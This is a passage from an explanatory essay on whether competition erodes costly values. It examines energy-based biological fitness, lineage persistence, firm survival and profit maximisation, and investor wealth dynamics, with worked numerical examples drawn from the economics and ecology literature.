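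He stated as a law that natural selection maximizes expected expansive energy, but he also said that this follows trivially from his revised concept of selection. The law therefore cannot show that energy decides which organisms prevail. That claim depends on his separate argument that water, space and minerals are surrogates for energy, which organisms seek only so far as they bring in more of it. For example, a desert plant with more sunlight than it can use competes for water because water lets it use the light. The law also has limits, since two competitors that interfere with each other can both end up with less energy than they started with, because either would lose by stopping first.

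Van Valen also thought that the energy available to life had been roughly constant for much of the past half-billion years. On that view, Lotka's unused residue hardly exists, and whatever one species gains, the others lose.

### Energy turned into offspring

The ecologists James Brown, Pablo Marquet and Mark Taper (1993), in *Evolution of Body-Size*, went back to offspring but measured them in energy. They defined fitness as reproductive power, the rate at which an organism converts energy into offspring. An animal must first acquire energy, at a rate K₀ that rises roughly as body mass to the power 0.75, and then turn it into young, at a rate K₁ that falls roughly as mass to the power −0.25. Since the two steps happen in sequence, the slower one holds back the whole:

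reproductive power = K₀K₁ / (K₀ + K₁)

Tiny animals cannot gather energy fast enough, and huge ones convert it into reproduction too slowly. The model puts the best size for a mammal at about 100 grams, and evidence from mammals on islands supports this figure. With the constants set to place the peak there, the formula gives a two-gram shrew about 20% of the maximum reproductive power, a ten-kilogram animal 42%, and a five-tonne elephant 9%. Elephants would be hard to explain if reproductive power were the whole of fitness.

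The biologist Jan Kozłowski objected that the rate at which an animal produces offspring is only one part of its fitness, because the animal must also stay alive to keep reproducing. *Coevolution of body size and metabolic rate in vertebrates* sets out his alternative, P(w)/m(w), where P(w) is the energy per unit of time that an animal of mass w has available for offspring and m(w) is its death rate. An animal that puts 100 kilojoules a day into offspring and can expect to live 100 days after maturity would put in 10,000 kilojoules in total, while one that puts in 60 a day but can expect to live 300 days would put in 18,000. This calculation leaves out the risk of dying before maturity, and in a growing population it also matters how early the young are born.

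### Equal fitness

If both rate and lifespan matter, they may offset each other. Brown, Hall and Sibly (2018), in *Equal fitness paradigm explained by a trade-off...*, tested this on data for more than a thousand species of animals, plants and microbes. They defined energetic fitness as

E = G × B × Q × F

G is generation time in years, and B is the new tissue that a gram of organism produces per year, including the growth of its young. Q is the energy in a gram of dry tissue, about 22.4 kilojoules whatever the species. F is the fraction of the new tissue that ends up in offspring that survive to breed. They found that G rises with body mass to the power 0.25 and B falls at the same rate, so their product does not change with body mass.

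| Dry body mass | Generation time | New tissue per gram per year | New tissue per gram per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 g | 3 years | 2.54 g | 7.6 g |
| 10 kg | 30 years | 0.254 g | 7.6 g |
| 100 tonnes | 300 years | 0.0254 g | 7.6 g |

If about 13% of that tissue survives in breeding offspring, each gram of parent leaves one gram of successor, containing about 22 kilojoules.

This weakens the case for ranking winners by energy capture. A whale uses more energy in a day than almost any other animal, but a bacterium produces far more biomass per gram. Energy per individual and energy per gram therefore rank the two in opposite order, though the difference per gram nearly disappears over a whole generation. Bacteria and whales have both lasted for many millions of years. Most captured energy also never reaches the next generation. By the same paper's estimates, about 0.6% of what a mammal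 takes in over its life ends up in surviving offspring, and about 2.5% of what a salmon takes in.

The figure of 22.4 follows from an assumption, since Brown and his co-authors obtained F = 0.13 by setting E equal to 22.4. In a stable population each parent leaves one successor on average, and a gram of any living thing contains 22.4 kilojoules. *Universal Rules of Life*, a later review that extends the theory, concedes that it may seem tautological. Separate estimates put F at 0.5 for a microbe that divides in two and about 0.15 for sockeye salmon. Combined with the table, a range of 0.1 to 0.5 for F would let E vary from 17 to 85 kilojoules per gram. That spread is small compared with twenty orders of magnitude in body mass, but selection acts on much smaller differences. In the worked example at the start, a 10% disadvantage cut a type from half the population to under 1% in fifty generations.

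Glazier (2026), in *Are All Species Created Equal?*, similarly objects that equal fitness merely restates that births balance deaths in a stable population. He also disputes the data, which give many small birds and mammals generation times of over ten years, longer than such animals usually live. When he compared production and lifespan for the same species, larger birds and mammals passed on less per gram, and species of similar size differed by a factor of a hundred or more. Deer and deer mice may each just replace themselves over a lifetime, but the mice breed younger and can multiply much faster when food is plentiful.

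The debate still depends on whether Lotka's condition holds. Brown and his co-authors accept that a fitter type exceeds 22.4 for a while, but they expect limits on energy to bring it back. The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij and two colleagues replied in a 2025 article that a steady state cannot explain why power and the number of species have increased over the history of life. Bownds (2025) reproduces the article's opening paragraph in *Energetics and evolutionary fitness*. In October 2026, Vermeij, Grosberg and Roopnarine added in *Reply to Burger et al.* that the energy available to life has almost certainly grown in the long run, partly through life's own activity. One species' gain is therefore another's loss only locally and temporarily.

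They nonetheless deny that the powerful eliminate the weak. They argue that selection favours as much power as an organism can get, but that low-powered species survive because powerful ones cannot effectively wipe them out and because the low-powered species help keep the living economy working. For a value-erosion argument, this means that losing share need not mean absolute loss. Holders of an uncompetitive value may end up with a tiny fraction of all the energy in use and still last indefinitely, provided they can hold on to the little they need.

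### Persisting without reproducing

In *Causal Processes, Fitness, and the Differential Persistence of Lineages* (2008), the philosopher Frédéric Bouchard proposed measuring fitness by how well a lineage persists, whether or not it multiplies. One of his examples is the quaking aspen, which spreads by sending up new trunks from its roots. A stand in Utah known as Pando has about 47,000 trunks and a single root system. It has grown enormously and adapted to its surroundings, yet by one reasonable count it is a single tree with no offspring.

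The biologist W. Ford Doolittle took the idea further in *Natural selection through survival alone, and the possibility of Gaia* (2014). Gaia is the hypothesis that living things together keep the Earth fit for life. Critics, including Doolittle himself in 1981, had objected that selection could not have produced such a system because the Earth has no offspring and no rivals. In 2014 he answered that things that never reproduce still undergo a kind of selection, because those with stabilizing features last longer and make up a growing share of the survivors.

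Suppose there are a thousand monasteries that never found daughter houses. Half are strict and have a 1% chance of closing each year, and the other half have a laxer rule and a 2% chance. After a century, about 183 strict houses and 66 lax ones remain, so the strict share has risen from 50% to 73%. After five centuries, about three monasteries remain, almost certainly all strict. Differences in persistence have raised the share of strict monasteries, but nearly all the monasteries have closed and none has become stricter.

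Doolittle replies that whatever lasts longer has more time to acquire a further safeguard. That is true, but the process is slow. Suppose a monastery has a one-in-a-thousand chance per century of discovering how to store grain well, and the same chance of discovering how to prevent fires. Its chance of discovering both in one century is one in a million. But if monasteries that store grain well found new houses until there are a thousand, one of them will probably discover fire prevention within about a century. Copying lets improvements build on each other, so persistence alone is a weak explanation of complex adaptation.

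Doolittle later compared lasting patterns to songs, which survive because new singers keep singing them. The nitrogen cycle persists in this way, as different microbes carry out its steps in different ages. A tradition can too, and it then depends more on a supply of new people than on the survival of any institution.

Persistence is a lenient measure of fitness for values, since a small community that lasts a thousand years scores well even if a neighbour becomes a million times richer. It has to be measured over a stated period, because the habits that carry a group through an ordinary century may be useless in a famine. Anyone using it also has to specify what must last, since a church may keep its name and buildings for centuries while its members come to believe something else.

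### Energy capture as a goal

Effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began online in 2022, treats something like the tendency Lotka described as a guide to action. Two pseudonymous writers, one of them the physicist Guillaume Verdon ("Beff Jezos"), wrote its founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). They hold that thermodynamics favours civilizations that are better at finding free energy and turning it into utility on ever larger scales, and that people should work with this tendency by speeding up technology and markets. They profess no special loyalty to biological life, so a future of machines that captured more energy could count as a success.

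The factual premise is weaker than arguments that competition erodes values require. Lotka's principle holds only while unused energy remains, as it would in unsettled space, and it describes the total flow of energy rather than which users prevail. Research in the equal-fitness debate also indicates that organisms with very different power can coexist for as long as anyone has been able to check.

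Even a stronger factual premise would not supply the goal. A process's tendency towards some state is no reason to want that state, just as iron's tendency to rust is no reason to leave a bridge unpainted. The word "utility" makes this gap easy to miss. If it means whatever people value, then more energy yields more utility only when its users care about the right things, which proponents of value-erosion arguments doubt. If it means only the capacity to capture more energy, then the principle amounts to pursuing energy for its own sake, and its defenders have to explain why anyone should care about that.

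## Profit: which firms survive competition

Economists have a version of the argument in which the units are firms and the currency is profit. A bakery that gives its unsold bread to a shelter, for example, should lose out to one that sells it as pig feed. People who reason this way often run together several claims of very different strength:

- **Alchian's claim:** the firms that survive are the ones that made a profit.
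- **Friedman's claim:** the firms that survive behave as if they maximised profit.
- **The erosion claim:** firms must in the end drop every value that costs them money.

### Positive profits and luck

The economist Armen Alchian (1950) pointed out in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that telling a manager to maximise profit does not help her when each plan has a range of possible results. She may have to choose between a plan with a higher average profit and one with a narrower spread of outcomes. Yet firms that lose money still disappear, whatever their managers were trying to do. To survive, a firm needs a positive profit, and for that it only has to do better than its actual competitors, so it can survive without making as much profit as it could.

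Alchian imagined thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows that road can predict where the cars will be the next day, though no driver planned anything. If the stations move to another road, different drivers keep going. The same reasoning lets economists predict the effect of a rise in wages, even if every manager says he never adjusts his workforce. After the rise, firms that happen to use less labour have lower costs, so more of them survive, and the average firm comes to use less labour.

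Long survival is therefore weak evidence of good policy. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops once both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years about a hundred pairs are still playing, and after a thousand years, if heirs take over, about a dozen. Someone who saw only those pairs might credit the leaders with great skill, although they are ahead by chance.

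If Alchian is right, the generous bakery survives as long as it covers its costs, so rivals threaten it only if they do well enough to push it into loss.

### Why Enke and Friedman expected more

Stephen Enke argued in 1951 that strong competition leaves only firms that have "almost or completely" optimised their position. Blume and Easley (2007) quote the passage in *Market Competition and Selection*. Enke applied the argument only to firms in active competition, not to isolated monopolies. Suppose the bakery could make 100 a week but gives away bread worth 30, so it makes 70. These profits attract new bakeries, and the price of bread falls until the best-run bakery only just covers its costs, including an ordinary return on its owner's money, while the generous bakery loses 30 a week.

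Milton Friedman made the claim more generally in 1953. He wrote that firms whose behaviour is consistent with maximising returns prosper and gain the resources to expand, while other firms tend to lose resources and can survive only if someone adds more "from outside". He concluded that natural selection helps to justify treating firms as profit maximisers, even if no manager calculates how to maximise profit.

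The erosion claim also assumes that the value costs money, although customers may pay extra for bread from a generous bakery and staff may accept lower wages there. It assumes that nobody outside the firm will make up the loss, though Friedman's wording allows for someone doing so. And values can move out of firms without disappearing. An owner who sells every loaf for the best price can give the shelter 30 a week from her own income, so Friedman's claim could be true of every bakery in the city while the shelter gets as much as before. Whether owners who give money away lose ground to owners who don't is a question about wealth rather than firms' profits.

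### Growth from retained earnings

Friedman did not work out how the process would operate, but Sidney Winter did, in papers from 1964 and 1971 and then with Richard Nelson in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). In their theory, a firm has routines, which are settled ways of setting prices, buying machines or running a warehouse, and it sometimes searches for better ones. Routines play the part that genes play in biology. A firm with a profitable routine earns more and reinvests some of the money to use that routine on a larger scale. The routine spreads through the firm's growth, without the firm having offspring.

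Suppose two firms start at the same size and reinvest everything they earn. One has a routine that returns 12% a year, and the other's returns 8%.

| Year | Share of the more profitable firm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 25 | 71% |
| 50 | 86% |
| 100 | 97% |

The less profitable firm loses share but still grows to 47 times its original size in fifty years. In Enke's argument the loss is absolute, because competition pushes the price down. Nelson and Winter's model of selection holds prices fixed and gives every firm the same technology, so a single routine is best throughout. They recognized this weakness and noted that a change in market conditions might change which rule is most profitable.

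The mechanism also requires profitable firms to expand, and many do not. In 2007 the economist Alex Coad tested this idea, which he called "growth of the fitter", on French manufacturers and found only a weak link between a firm's profit rate and its later growth. Giulio Bottazzi, Giovanni Dosi and colleagues reached a similar result when they compared French and Italian manufacturers. A profitable firm may pay out its earnings or choose not to grow, and an unprofitable one may borrow to expand. The weaker this link is, the more slowly values could erode. With full reinvestment, the 12% firm doubles its size relative to the 8% firm in about nineteen years. If the same advantage added only half a percentage point to annual growth, doubling would take about 140 years.

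### Why a profit-maximising firm goes bankrupt

In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) accounted for uncertainty and reached almost the opposite conclusion to Friedman's. In their model, an entrepreneur raises money from investors, spends some of it on unrecoverable start-up costs, and keeps the rest as working capital. Earnings are random but positive on average. At every moment the entrepreneur chooses how much to pay out, and the firm fails when its capital reaches zero.

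Profit here means the expected total of all payouts to investors, with later payouts discounted at the market rate of interest. Total earnings would be a poor definition because every payout leaves the firm closer to bankruptcy. An entrepreneur who maximized expected total earnings would therefore never pay anything out, and the investors would get nothing.

For a profit-maximising firm with little capital, a dollar kept is worth more than a dollar paid out, because it makes bankruptcy less likely. Each further dollar kept adds less protection, and at some level of capital, which Dutta and Radner call b*, a dollar is worth the same kept or paid out. The best policy is to pay out only the capital in excess of b*.

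Under this policy the firm fails with probability one, and the expected time until it does is finite. Its capital never rises above b*, and each time it reaches that ceiling there is some chance that a run of losses will take it to zero before it recovers. That chance may be small, but it does not shrink as the firm gets older.

How long a firm lasts depends partly on how much its earnings vary. Suppose a firm earns an average of $10 million a year, with a standard deviation of $20 million, and the interest rate is 5%. Under Dutta and Radner's formulas, its capital ceiling is about $84 million, and a firm that starts at the ceiling lasts 121 years on average. If the standard deviation is $30 million, the ceiling rises to $120 million but the average life falls to 48 years.

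Now suppose the firm pays out a fixed amount w each year, less than its average earnings m, and lets the rest accumulate. The probability that it never fails is

1 − exp(−2(m − w)y/s)

where y is its starting capital and s is the variance of its yearly earnings. The firm with a standard deviation of 20 has a variance of 400. If it starts with 84 and pays out 5 a year, it has an 88% chance of lasting forever, because its growing reserve makes each new run of losses less dangerous than the last.

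This safety makes the firm less valuable to investors. Its steady payouts are worth about 94 in today's money, compared with 200 for those of a profit maximiser with the same starting capital, so an investor who could choose freely between the two would pick the profit maximiser.

### Who would finance a firm that does not maximise?

Which firms survive depends on how much the best firms could earn and how many of them there are. If there are enough top firms to absorb all the money investors have, competition raises the market return to the most that any firm can offer. Only profit maximisers then get money, and all of them eventually fail. But if firms differ in how productive they can be, the market return settles at a level that weaker firms can match, so a better firm can pay investors that return and have money left over.

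Dutta and Radner give an example of how an entrepreneur might use the surplus. She runs the firm exactly as a profit maximiser would and pays the investors their share, but she leaves her own share in the firm. When an otherwise identical profit-maximising firm would go bankrupt, hers may still have a reserve, and from then on she pays out less than the firm earns on average. Her investors have received the market return throughout, and the firm has some chance of lasting forever.

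Finally, they let a similar group of new firms enter at regular intervals. The number of profit maximisers levels off, because old ones fail about as fast as new ones arrive. Firms that never fail keep accumulating, so in the long run almost none of the surviving firms are profit maximisers.

The theorem describes the proportions of firms in the long run, but these can take thousands of years to emerge. Suppose that each year brings a hundred profit maximisers, which last 120 years on average, and one firm that will never fail. The number of profit maximisers levels off at about 12,000, and the immortal firms take 12,000 years to match it. If fifty immortal firms arrived each year, they would take 240 years. The economy may change greatly in that time.

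### What the result assumes

Several of the model's assumptions matter:

- **Decreasing returns.** Extra capital raises a firm's average earnings by less than the market interest on that capital. Otherwise it might never be worth paying money out.
- **Risk.** Every way of running the firm involves some risk, and the firm cannot insure it away.
- **Costly rescue.** A firm with no capital left closes. If investors would refinance it cheaply every time, a profit maximiser could go through endless crises and survive. Dutta and Radner reply that if each rescue costs more than the last, the entrepreneur will eventually prefer to scrap the firm.
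- **Varied entrants.** Some new firms must have entrepreneurs who want something other than maximum profit, and must be productive enough to attract investors anyway.

The model also leaves out takeovers. Firms that hold back money would tempt raiders most, because a raider could buy one and pay its reserve out to herself. Dutta and Radner think the threat of takeover might limit hoarding without ending it, since takeovers are expensive and can destroy knowledge that only the old managers have.

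They find that Friedman's argument holds in one case, when everyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit. No profit-seeking investor would then invest in anything else. If copying takes time, the argument fails as long as some differences between firms remain in the meantime.

Their theorem also measures success by the number of firms, and measuring it by wealth might give a different answer. They mention a 1992 model by Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram in which firms that aim to survive come to make up most of the population, while the few remaining profit maximisers come to hold most of the wealth. Saying that one type "wins" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies whether that means more firms or more wealth.

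None of this helps the generous bakery much, because in the survival formula money given to a shelter has the same effect as money paid to investors. Both reduce what the firm can add to its reserve. If the firm with an 88% chance of lasting forever also gave away 3 a year, its chance would fall to 57%. Dutta and Radner refute the claim that survivors must maximise profit, but in their model thrift improves a firm's chance of survival. A generous firm can last, provided its earnings cover both the gifts and a growing reserve.

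### When prices move

In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, Blume and Easley (2002) removed the uncertainty and let prices respond to what firms produce. In their main model, each firm has one owner, who spends part of its revenue every year and uses the rest to buy inputs for the next year. There is no market in which firms can raise capital.

If a profit maximiser consistently earns a higher return than an equally patient owner, the other owner's share of all capital shrinks towards zero. But patience matters as much as return. In a simple version of the model, an owner's capital grows each year by her return multiplied by the fraction of revenue she reinvests. An owner who turns each 100 into 112 and reinvests 94% of it has about 105 for the next year. An owner who turns 100 into only 110 but reinvests 97% has almost 107. If both start with the same capital, after a century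 the second owner has nearly four times as much as the first. In this model, spending profits on an orchestra reduces an owner's share of capital just as much as spending them on yachts.

A firm that is the only producer of something people need survives however badly its owner runs it, because if it shrank towards nothing, the price of its product would rise until the firm was profitable again.

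The economy as a whole can also fail to settle down, and inefficient firms may then push out efficient ones. Suppose one firm turns each unit of capital into one left shoe, and another turns it into one right shoe. When there are too many left shoes, their price falls, so the left-shoe firm has little to reinvest, and the following year there are too many right shoes. If the price of each kind alternates yearly between 1.6 and 0.6, with one high when the other is low, each specialist turns 1 unit of capital into 0.96 over two years. A third firm that turns each unit of capital into 0.46 of each kind of shoe earns 1.012 every year, and so turns 1 unit into 1.024 over the same two years. The third firm grows while the specialists shrink, even though the specialists could together make 0.5 of each kind from one unit of capital split between them.

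Blume and Easley's example has four firms and two goods. Efficient production would use only two of the firms. But when consumers want the goods in nearly fixed proportions, the economy falls into a cycle, and in the extreme cases only the two inefficient firms survive. If an entrepreneur with one of the efficient technologies enters an economy that has only the two inefficient firms, she loses her money, even if she starts with a third of all the capital.

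Such a complete reversal requires unusual tastes. In the four-firm example, both efficient firms disappear only when a 10% change in relative prices shifts the mix of goods that people buy by little more than 1%. The first inefficient firm can survive when the same price change shifts the mix by about 3.6%, which is less unusual. If the two efficient firms merged, they could divide capital sensibly between them, and the inefficient firms would disappear.

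A capital market might do the same job, because investors who foresaw a bad year for left shoes would move their money first. But if all investors have correct expectations, firms that fail to maximise profit never get money, so there are none for selection to eliminate. If some investors have mistaken expectations, they may keep bad firms going until their own money runs out.

The economist Tjalling Koopmans had objected to this use of natural selection decades earlier. He argued that if selection is the reason for believing that firms maximise profit, economists should build selection into their theories instead of assuming its result. Blume and Easley's cycles support him, because an economist who assumed the result would have wrongly predicted that the efficient firms survive.

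### Spite

Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that when firms have market power, profit maximisers can be poor survivors because a rival may spitefully give up some of its own profit to hurt them. Suppose two firms sell water from the same spring at no cost, and the price in pence is 120 minus the total number of bottles they sell. If each sells 40 bottles, the price is 40 and each earns 1,600 pence, and neither can earn more by changing its own output alone. If one firm sells 50 instead, the price falls to 30. That firm earns 1,500 pence, 100 less than before, but its rival, still selling 40, earns only 1,200.

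If survival depends on doing better than the competitor, as in Alchian's race, the spiteful firm has improved its chances. Competition then works against a value such as fair dealing with rivals, and it would also put some pressure on a firm that cared only about its own profit.

### Why corporations hardly evolve

In the models so far, competition only selects among routines that already exist. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky argues that cumulative selection on firms is very weak, because firms pass on their characteristics poorly and have had few generations.

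Much of a corporation's character comes from its leaders, and a company cannot copy them when it founds a subsidiary. If each generation of companies kept half of its parent's distinctive traits, great-great-grandchildren would keep about 6%, and the effects of selection would almost disappear after a few generations. DNA copying introduces only about one error per hundred million letters per generation, so a gene with a 3% advantage can spread through a population over 768 generations and still be there for a later gene to build on. At 25 years per corporate generation, 768 generations would take more than 19,000 years.

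Yudkowsky also compares how much information selection and design supply. A round of bankruptcies that removes half the firms in an industry supplies one bit, equivalent to one yes-or-no answer. Complex features of a company take hundreds of bits to specify, and people supply nearly all of them by design. So a company's values come mostly from what its founders and managers want and what they think competition will force on them. A manager who expects the bakery to fail may stop giving bread away years before losses would have forced her to.

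He contrasts corporations with tiny machines that could copy themselves exactly. These would have the faithful inheritance that corporations lack, possibly for thousands of generations. But if the machines multiplied without restraint, they might use up all the material on Earth within a small number of generations.

George Weinberg, a reader, commented on Yudkowsky's essay that other corporations may copy a successful idea without anything like biological reproduction. Alchian had already described imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity, and failed attempts at it as one source of new ideas. Another reader doubted that copying works so well, citing statistical quality control, which W. Edwards Deming and others had promoted to American manufacturers from the 1930s to the 1980s. He said few companies had adopted it, even after the United States created a national quality award in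 1987.

Imitation can also spread customs that had nothing to do with a firm's success. Alchian describes managers copying what successful firms have in common, often without knowing which parts mattered. If a few rich bakeries happen to give bread away, others may start doing so just because those bakeries are rich.

### One round of selection

Even if corporations hardly evolve, a single round of selection can matter, as in the earlier case of the machine with a broken off-switch. For example, a recession might close every generous bakery in a city.

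Whether the value returns depends on who opens the next bakeries. Suppose 30% of people who open a bakery want to give bread away, generous bakeries fail at a rate of 7% a year and the others at 5%, and a new bakery replaces each one that closes. The generous share then settles at about 23%, seven percentage points lower than it would be if both kinds failed at the same rate. If a recession removed every generous bakery at once, new founders would bring the share halfway back to 23% in about eleven years.

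Corporations pass on their traits poorly, which protects values in one way, because the character of today's surviving firms has little influence on that of new ones. The protection would weaken if, for example, founders learned from a recession that generosity ruins bakeries, or if the surviving bakeries opened so many branches that nobody needed a new one.

### How much room is left, and when it closes

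A firm can afford to act on a costly value if it could earn more than it must pay its investors to stay in business. If a firm with capital of 1,000 could return 12% a year and its investors accept 8%, it can spend 40 a year on free bread, higher wages or a reserve. This surplus comes from an advantage competitors cannot easily match, such as a patent, a good location or an unusually skilled team. It also exists wherever competitors are wasteful, because prices then stay above what an efficient firm needs to charge.

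The gap closes as competitors learn to do what the firm does. If any investor could immediately make an exact copy of the best bakery, prices would fall until it earned only the market return, and a bakery with the same costs that still gave away bread would make a loss. This is the one case in which Dutta and Radner find that Friedman's argument holds. It also requires faithful copying, and Yudkowsky gives the lack of such copying as a reason why corporations hardly evolve. While good firms remain hard to copy, competition puts little pressure on their values.

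Even with perfect copying, the argument depends on investors caring only about returns. An investor who accepts lower returns, or covers the bakery's losses herself, can keep the generous bakery open for as long as her money lasts.

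## Wealth: which investors end up owning the most

An investor can cover a generous bakery's losses only while she has money, so the fate of generous firms depends partly on which investors stay rich. In this version of the argument, investors are the competitors, and an investor's fitness is her share of all wealth. Most of the models below have a fixed set of investors who live forever and don't reproduce, but their fortunes grow at different rates, so one investor can come to own almost everything.

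Financial economists have relied on this idea since the 1960s, when Paul Cootner and Eugene Fama argued that investors who forecast well would accumulate wealth until their forecasts dominated market prices. Neither modeled the process formally, and later formal models produced more complicated results.

### The Kelly rule

The first piece is a betting rule that John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published in 1956. Blume's *Wealth Dynamics in Competitive Markets* (2011) introduces it with a simple game. A gambler makes fifty bets and wins two in three on average. She gains the amount she staked when she wins and loses it when she loses.

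To maximize her expected final wealth, she should bet everything every time. Each bet raises her expected wealth by a third, so fifty bets multiply it by 1.77 million. But a single loss leaves her with nothing, and the chance of winning all fifty bets is about 1.6 in a billion.

Suppose she instead stakes a fixed fraction f of her wealth each time. A win multiplies her wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. In the long run two thirds of the bets are wins, so the logarithm of her wealth grows per bet by

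g(f) = (2/3) log(1 + f) + (1/3) log(1 − f)

This is largest where (2/3)/(1 + f) = (1/3)/(1 − f), which gives f = 1/3. Staking a third of her wealth each time is the Kelly rule for this game. The table shows her wealth after fifty bets as a multiple of her starting wealth.

| Stake each time | Average over all possible outcomes | If two thirds of the bets win |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| 33% | 194 | 17 |
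| 60% | 9,100 | 1.5 |
| 70% | 36,000 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 1.77 million | 0 |

A gambler who stakes any other fixed fraction of their wealth will almost certainly fall behind the Kelly gambler if both play for long enough. A more cautious person may still reasonably prefer a smaller stake.

Which gambler does best also depends on whether we compare individuals or types. If a billion people each played their own game and bet everything every round, we would expect one or two to have any money left after fifty rounds, each with about a quadrillion times the original stake. Those survivors would together own far more than a billion Kelly gamblers would. After a hundred rounds, the chance that any of the billion had money left would be about one in 400 million. In 1991 Bradford DeLong and three colleagues argued that overconfident traders could thrive as a group even though each one's share of wealth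 eventually falls. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, reply that in any finite group the reckless traders' combined share also ends up near zero. They are right about the long run, but a large group can stay ahead for a long time before that happens.

Mistaken beliefs also slow growth. A gambler who thinks her chance of winning is three quarters will stake half her wealth, and her growth rate falls from 0.0566 to 0.0393 per bet. The loss of 0.0174 equals a standard measure of error called relative entropy:

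I = Σ p log(p/q)

Here p is the true probability of an outcome, q is the probability that the gambler gives it, and the sum runs over all outcomes. Relative entropy is zero only when her beliefs are exactly right. Blume shows that, whatever assets are on offer, acting on false beliefs never reduces an investor's growth by more than the relative entropy.

### A rational investor can lose to a superstitious one

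Prices in a market depend on what everyone buys, unlike the fixed odds a gambler faces at a casino. In 1992 Blume and Easley found that selection in such markets favours the rule with the highest expected growth in its user's share of wealth. If exactly one investor uses that rule, she eventually owns everything, and prices become what they would be if she were the only investor. An investor has the best rule if she saves at least as large a fraction of her wealth as anyone else and divides her savings among bets on the possible outcomes in proportion to their true probabilities.

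A rational investor need not maximize the growth rate of her wealth. Suppose that a coin lands heads 80% of the time, that each unit bet on the correct side returns two units, and that everyone reinvests everything. An investor who knows the odds might dislike risk enough to put two thirds of her money on heads and the rest on tails. Her rival puts 75% on heads because 75 is his lucky number. His stake is closer to 80%, so his wealth relative to hers doubles about every nineteen tosses.

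The 1992 comparison between accurate and inaccurate investors assumed that all of them saved in the same way. *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) let investors choose how much to save, and found that among equally patient investors, those with accurate predictions end up richest. A cautious investor with accurate predictions no longer loses to an inaccurate one when she can adjust her saving as well as her bets.

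### The survival index

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this result to investors who differ in patience. They assumed that total output stays within fixed limits and that markets are complete, meaning that people can buy a claim that pays out on any possible future event, such as one unit of food if the next toss is heads. Each investor has a discount factor β. An investor with a β of 0.95 values a benefit next year at 95% of the same benefit now.

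In such a market, people trade until the quantity

λ β^t π u′(c)

is the same for every investor, at each date t and after each possible history of events. Here π is the probability that the investor gave to that history, and c is her consumption. The term u′(c) is the value to her of a little more consumption, which is high when she consumes little. The constant λ depends on her starting wealth. If an investor is impatient or badly mistaken, β^t π becomes very small, so u′(c) must become very large, which means that she consumes almost nothing. Earlier, she sold her claims on the future that actually happened, because it seemed to her too distant or too unlikely to matter.

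If each period's events are independent, as with coin tosses, an investor's fate in the long run depends on her survival index:

s = log β − I

Any investor whose index is below the market's highest eventually consumes almost nothing. Attitudes to risk are not part of the index. They affect how quickly an investor's consumption shrinks, but not whether it does.

Suppose two investors trade claims on the tosses of a fair coin. One is patient but wrongly believes heads has a probability of 0.6. The other knows the coin is fair but is less patient.

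| Investor | β | Believed chance of heads | log β | I | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, mistaken | 0.98 | 0.6 | −0.0202 | 0.0204 | −0.0406 |
| Less patient, correct | 0.95 | 0.5 | −0.0513 | 0 | −0.0513 |

The patient investor ends up with almost all the wealth. If both investors have logarithmic utility, so that each values a doubling of consumption equally however rich she is, the patient investor's consumption relative to the other's doubles about every 65 periods and grows about a thousandfold in 650. As her share grows, the price of a claim on heads settles near 0.6, although the coin is fair. She would still come out ahead if she believed the probability of heads was as high as about 0.62. A third investor with a discount factor of 0.98 and correct beliefs would overtake both of them.

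When investors are equally patient and have logarithmic utility, their shares of consumption change by the same equation as the shares of types in a biological population. Norman (2020), in *Market Selection with an Endogenous State*, shows that each investor's share is multiplied every period by her probability for what happened divided by the market's average probability for it. An investor who gave heads a probability of 0.6 when the average was 0.5 has a fitness of 1.2 whenever heads comes up. In the notation of the Price equation, this is q′ = qw, where w is the factor that multiplies an investor's share, not a number of offspring.

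Two investors can also tie. Suppose a coin is fair, but one investor believes the probability of heads is 0.6 and the other believes it is 0.4. If they are equally patient, they have the same index, and their relative wealth depends on how many more heads than tails have come up. After a hundred tosses the difference is typically about ten, which makes one investor 58 times as rich as the other. Later tosses can reverse their positions. Neither disappears, although both would lose to an equally patient investor who knew the coin was fair.

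### When the index fails

Blume and Easley (2010), in *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics*, name three conditions under which investors with accurate beliefs may not end up owning the most: investors differ in patience as well as in beliefs, as in the example above; markets are incomplete; or consumption grows quickly.

Their 2008 survey gives an example of an incomplete market. Two people save by buying the same asset, which doubles their money each period. One knows this, but the other believes it triples. Both prefer to save more when they expect higher returns, so the accurate investor saves a quarter of her wealth each period and the optimist saves three eighths of his. They earn the same return, but because the optimist's false belief makes him save more, the accurate investor's share of their combined wealth falls from a half to 2.5% in nine periods. She could profit from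 his mistake if she could bet against him, but nobody sells a suitable claim.

People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and they differ in how strongly this affects them, so in a growing economy two investors with the same patience and beliefs can save at different rates. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) adds risk aversion to the index for such an economy. It finds that investors with false beliefs lose out if everyone has the same preferences, but "excessively" slowly when the model uses realistic numbers. Even slight differences in preferences can let an investor with badly wrong beliefs dominate the market.

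Complete markets reward accurate beliefs, but they also let people with mistaken beliefs willingly trade away their future consumption. Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) argue in *A Case for Incomplete Markets* that restricting trade can sometimes make people better off when their beliefs differ.

### Which values cost their holders wealth

Investors do better on the survival index if they are more patient and have more accurate beliefs. The index contains no term for cruelty or indifference, so a value reduces its holder's share of wealth only if it leads her to consume more, give more away or judge less well. Two investors with the same forecasts and the same saving rate keep the same relative wealth, even if one loves humanity and the other despises it.

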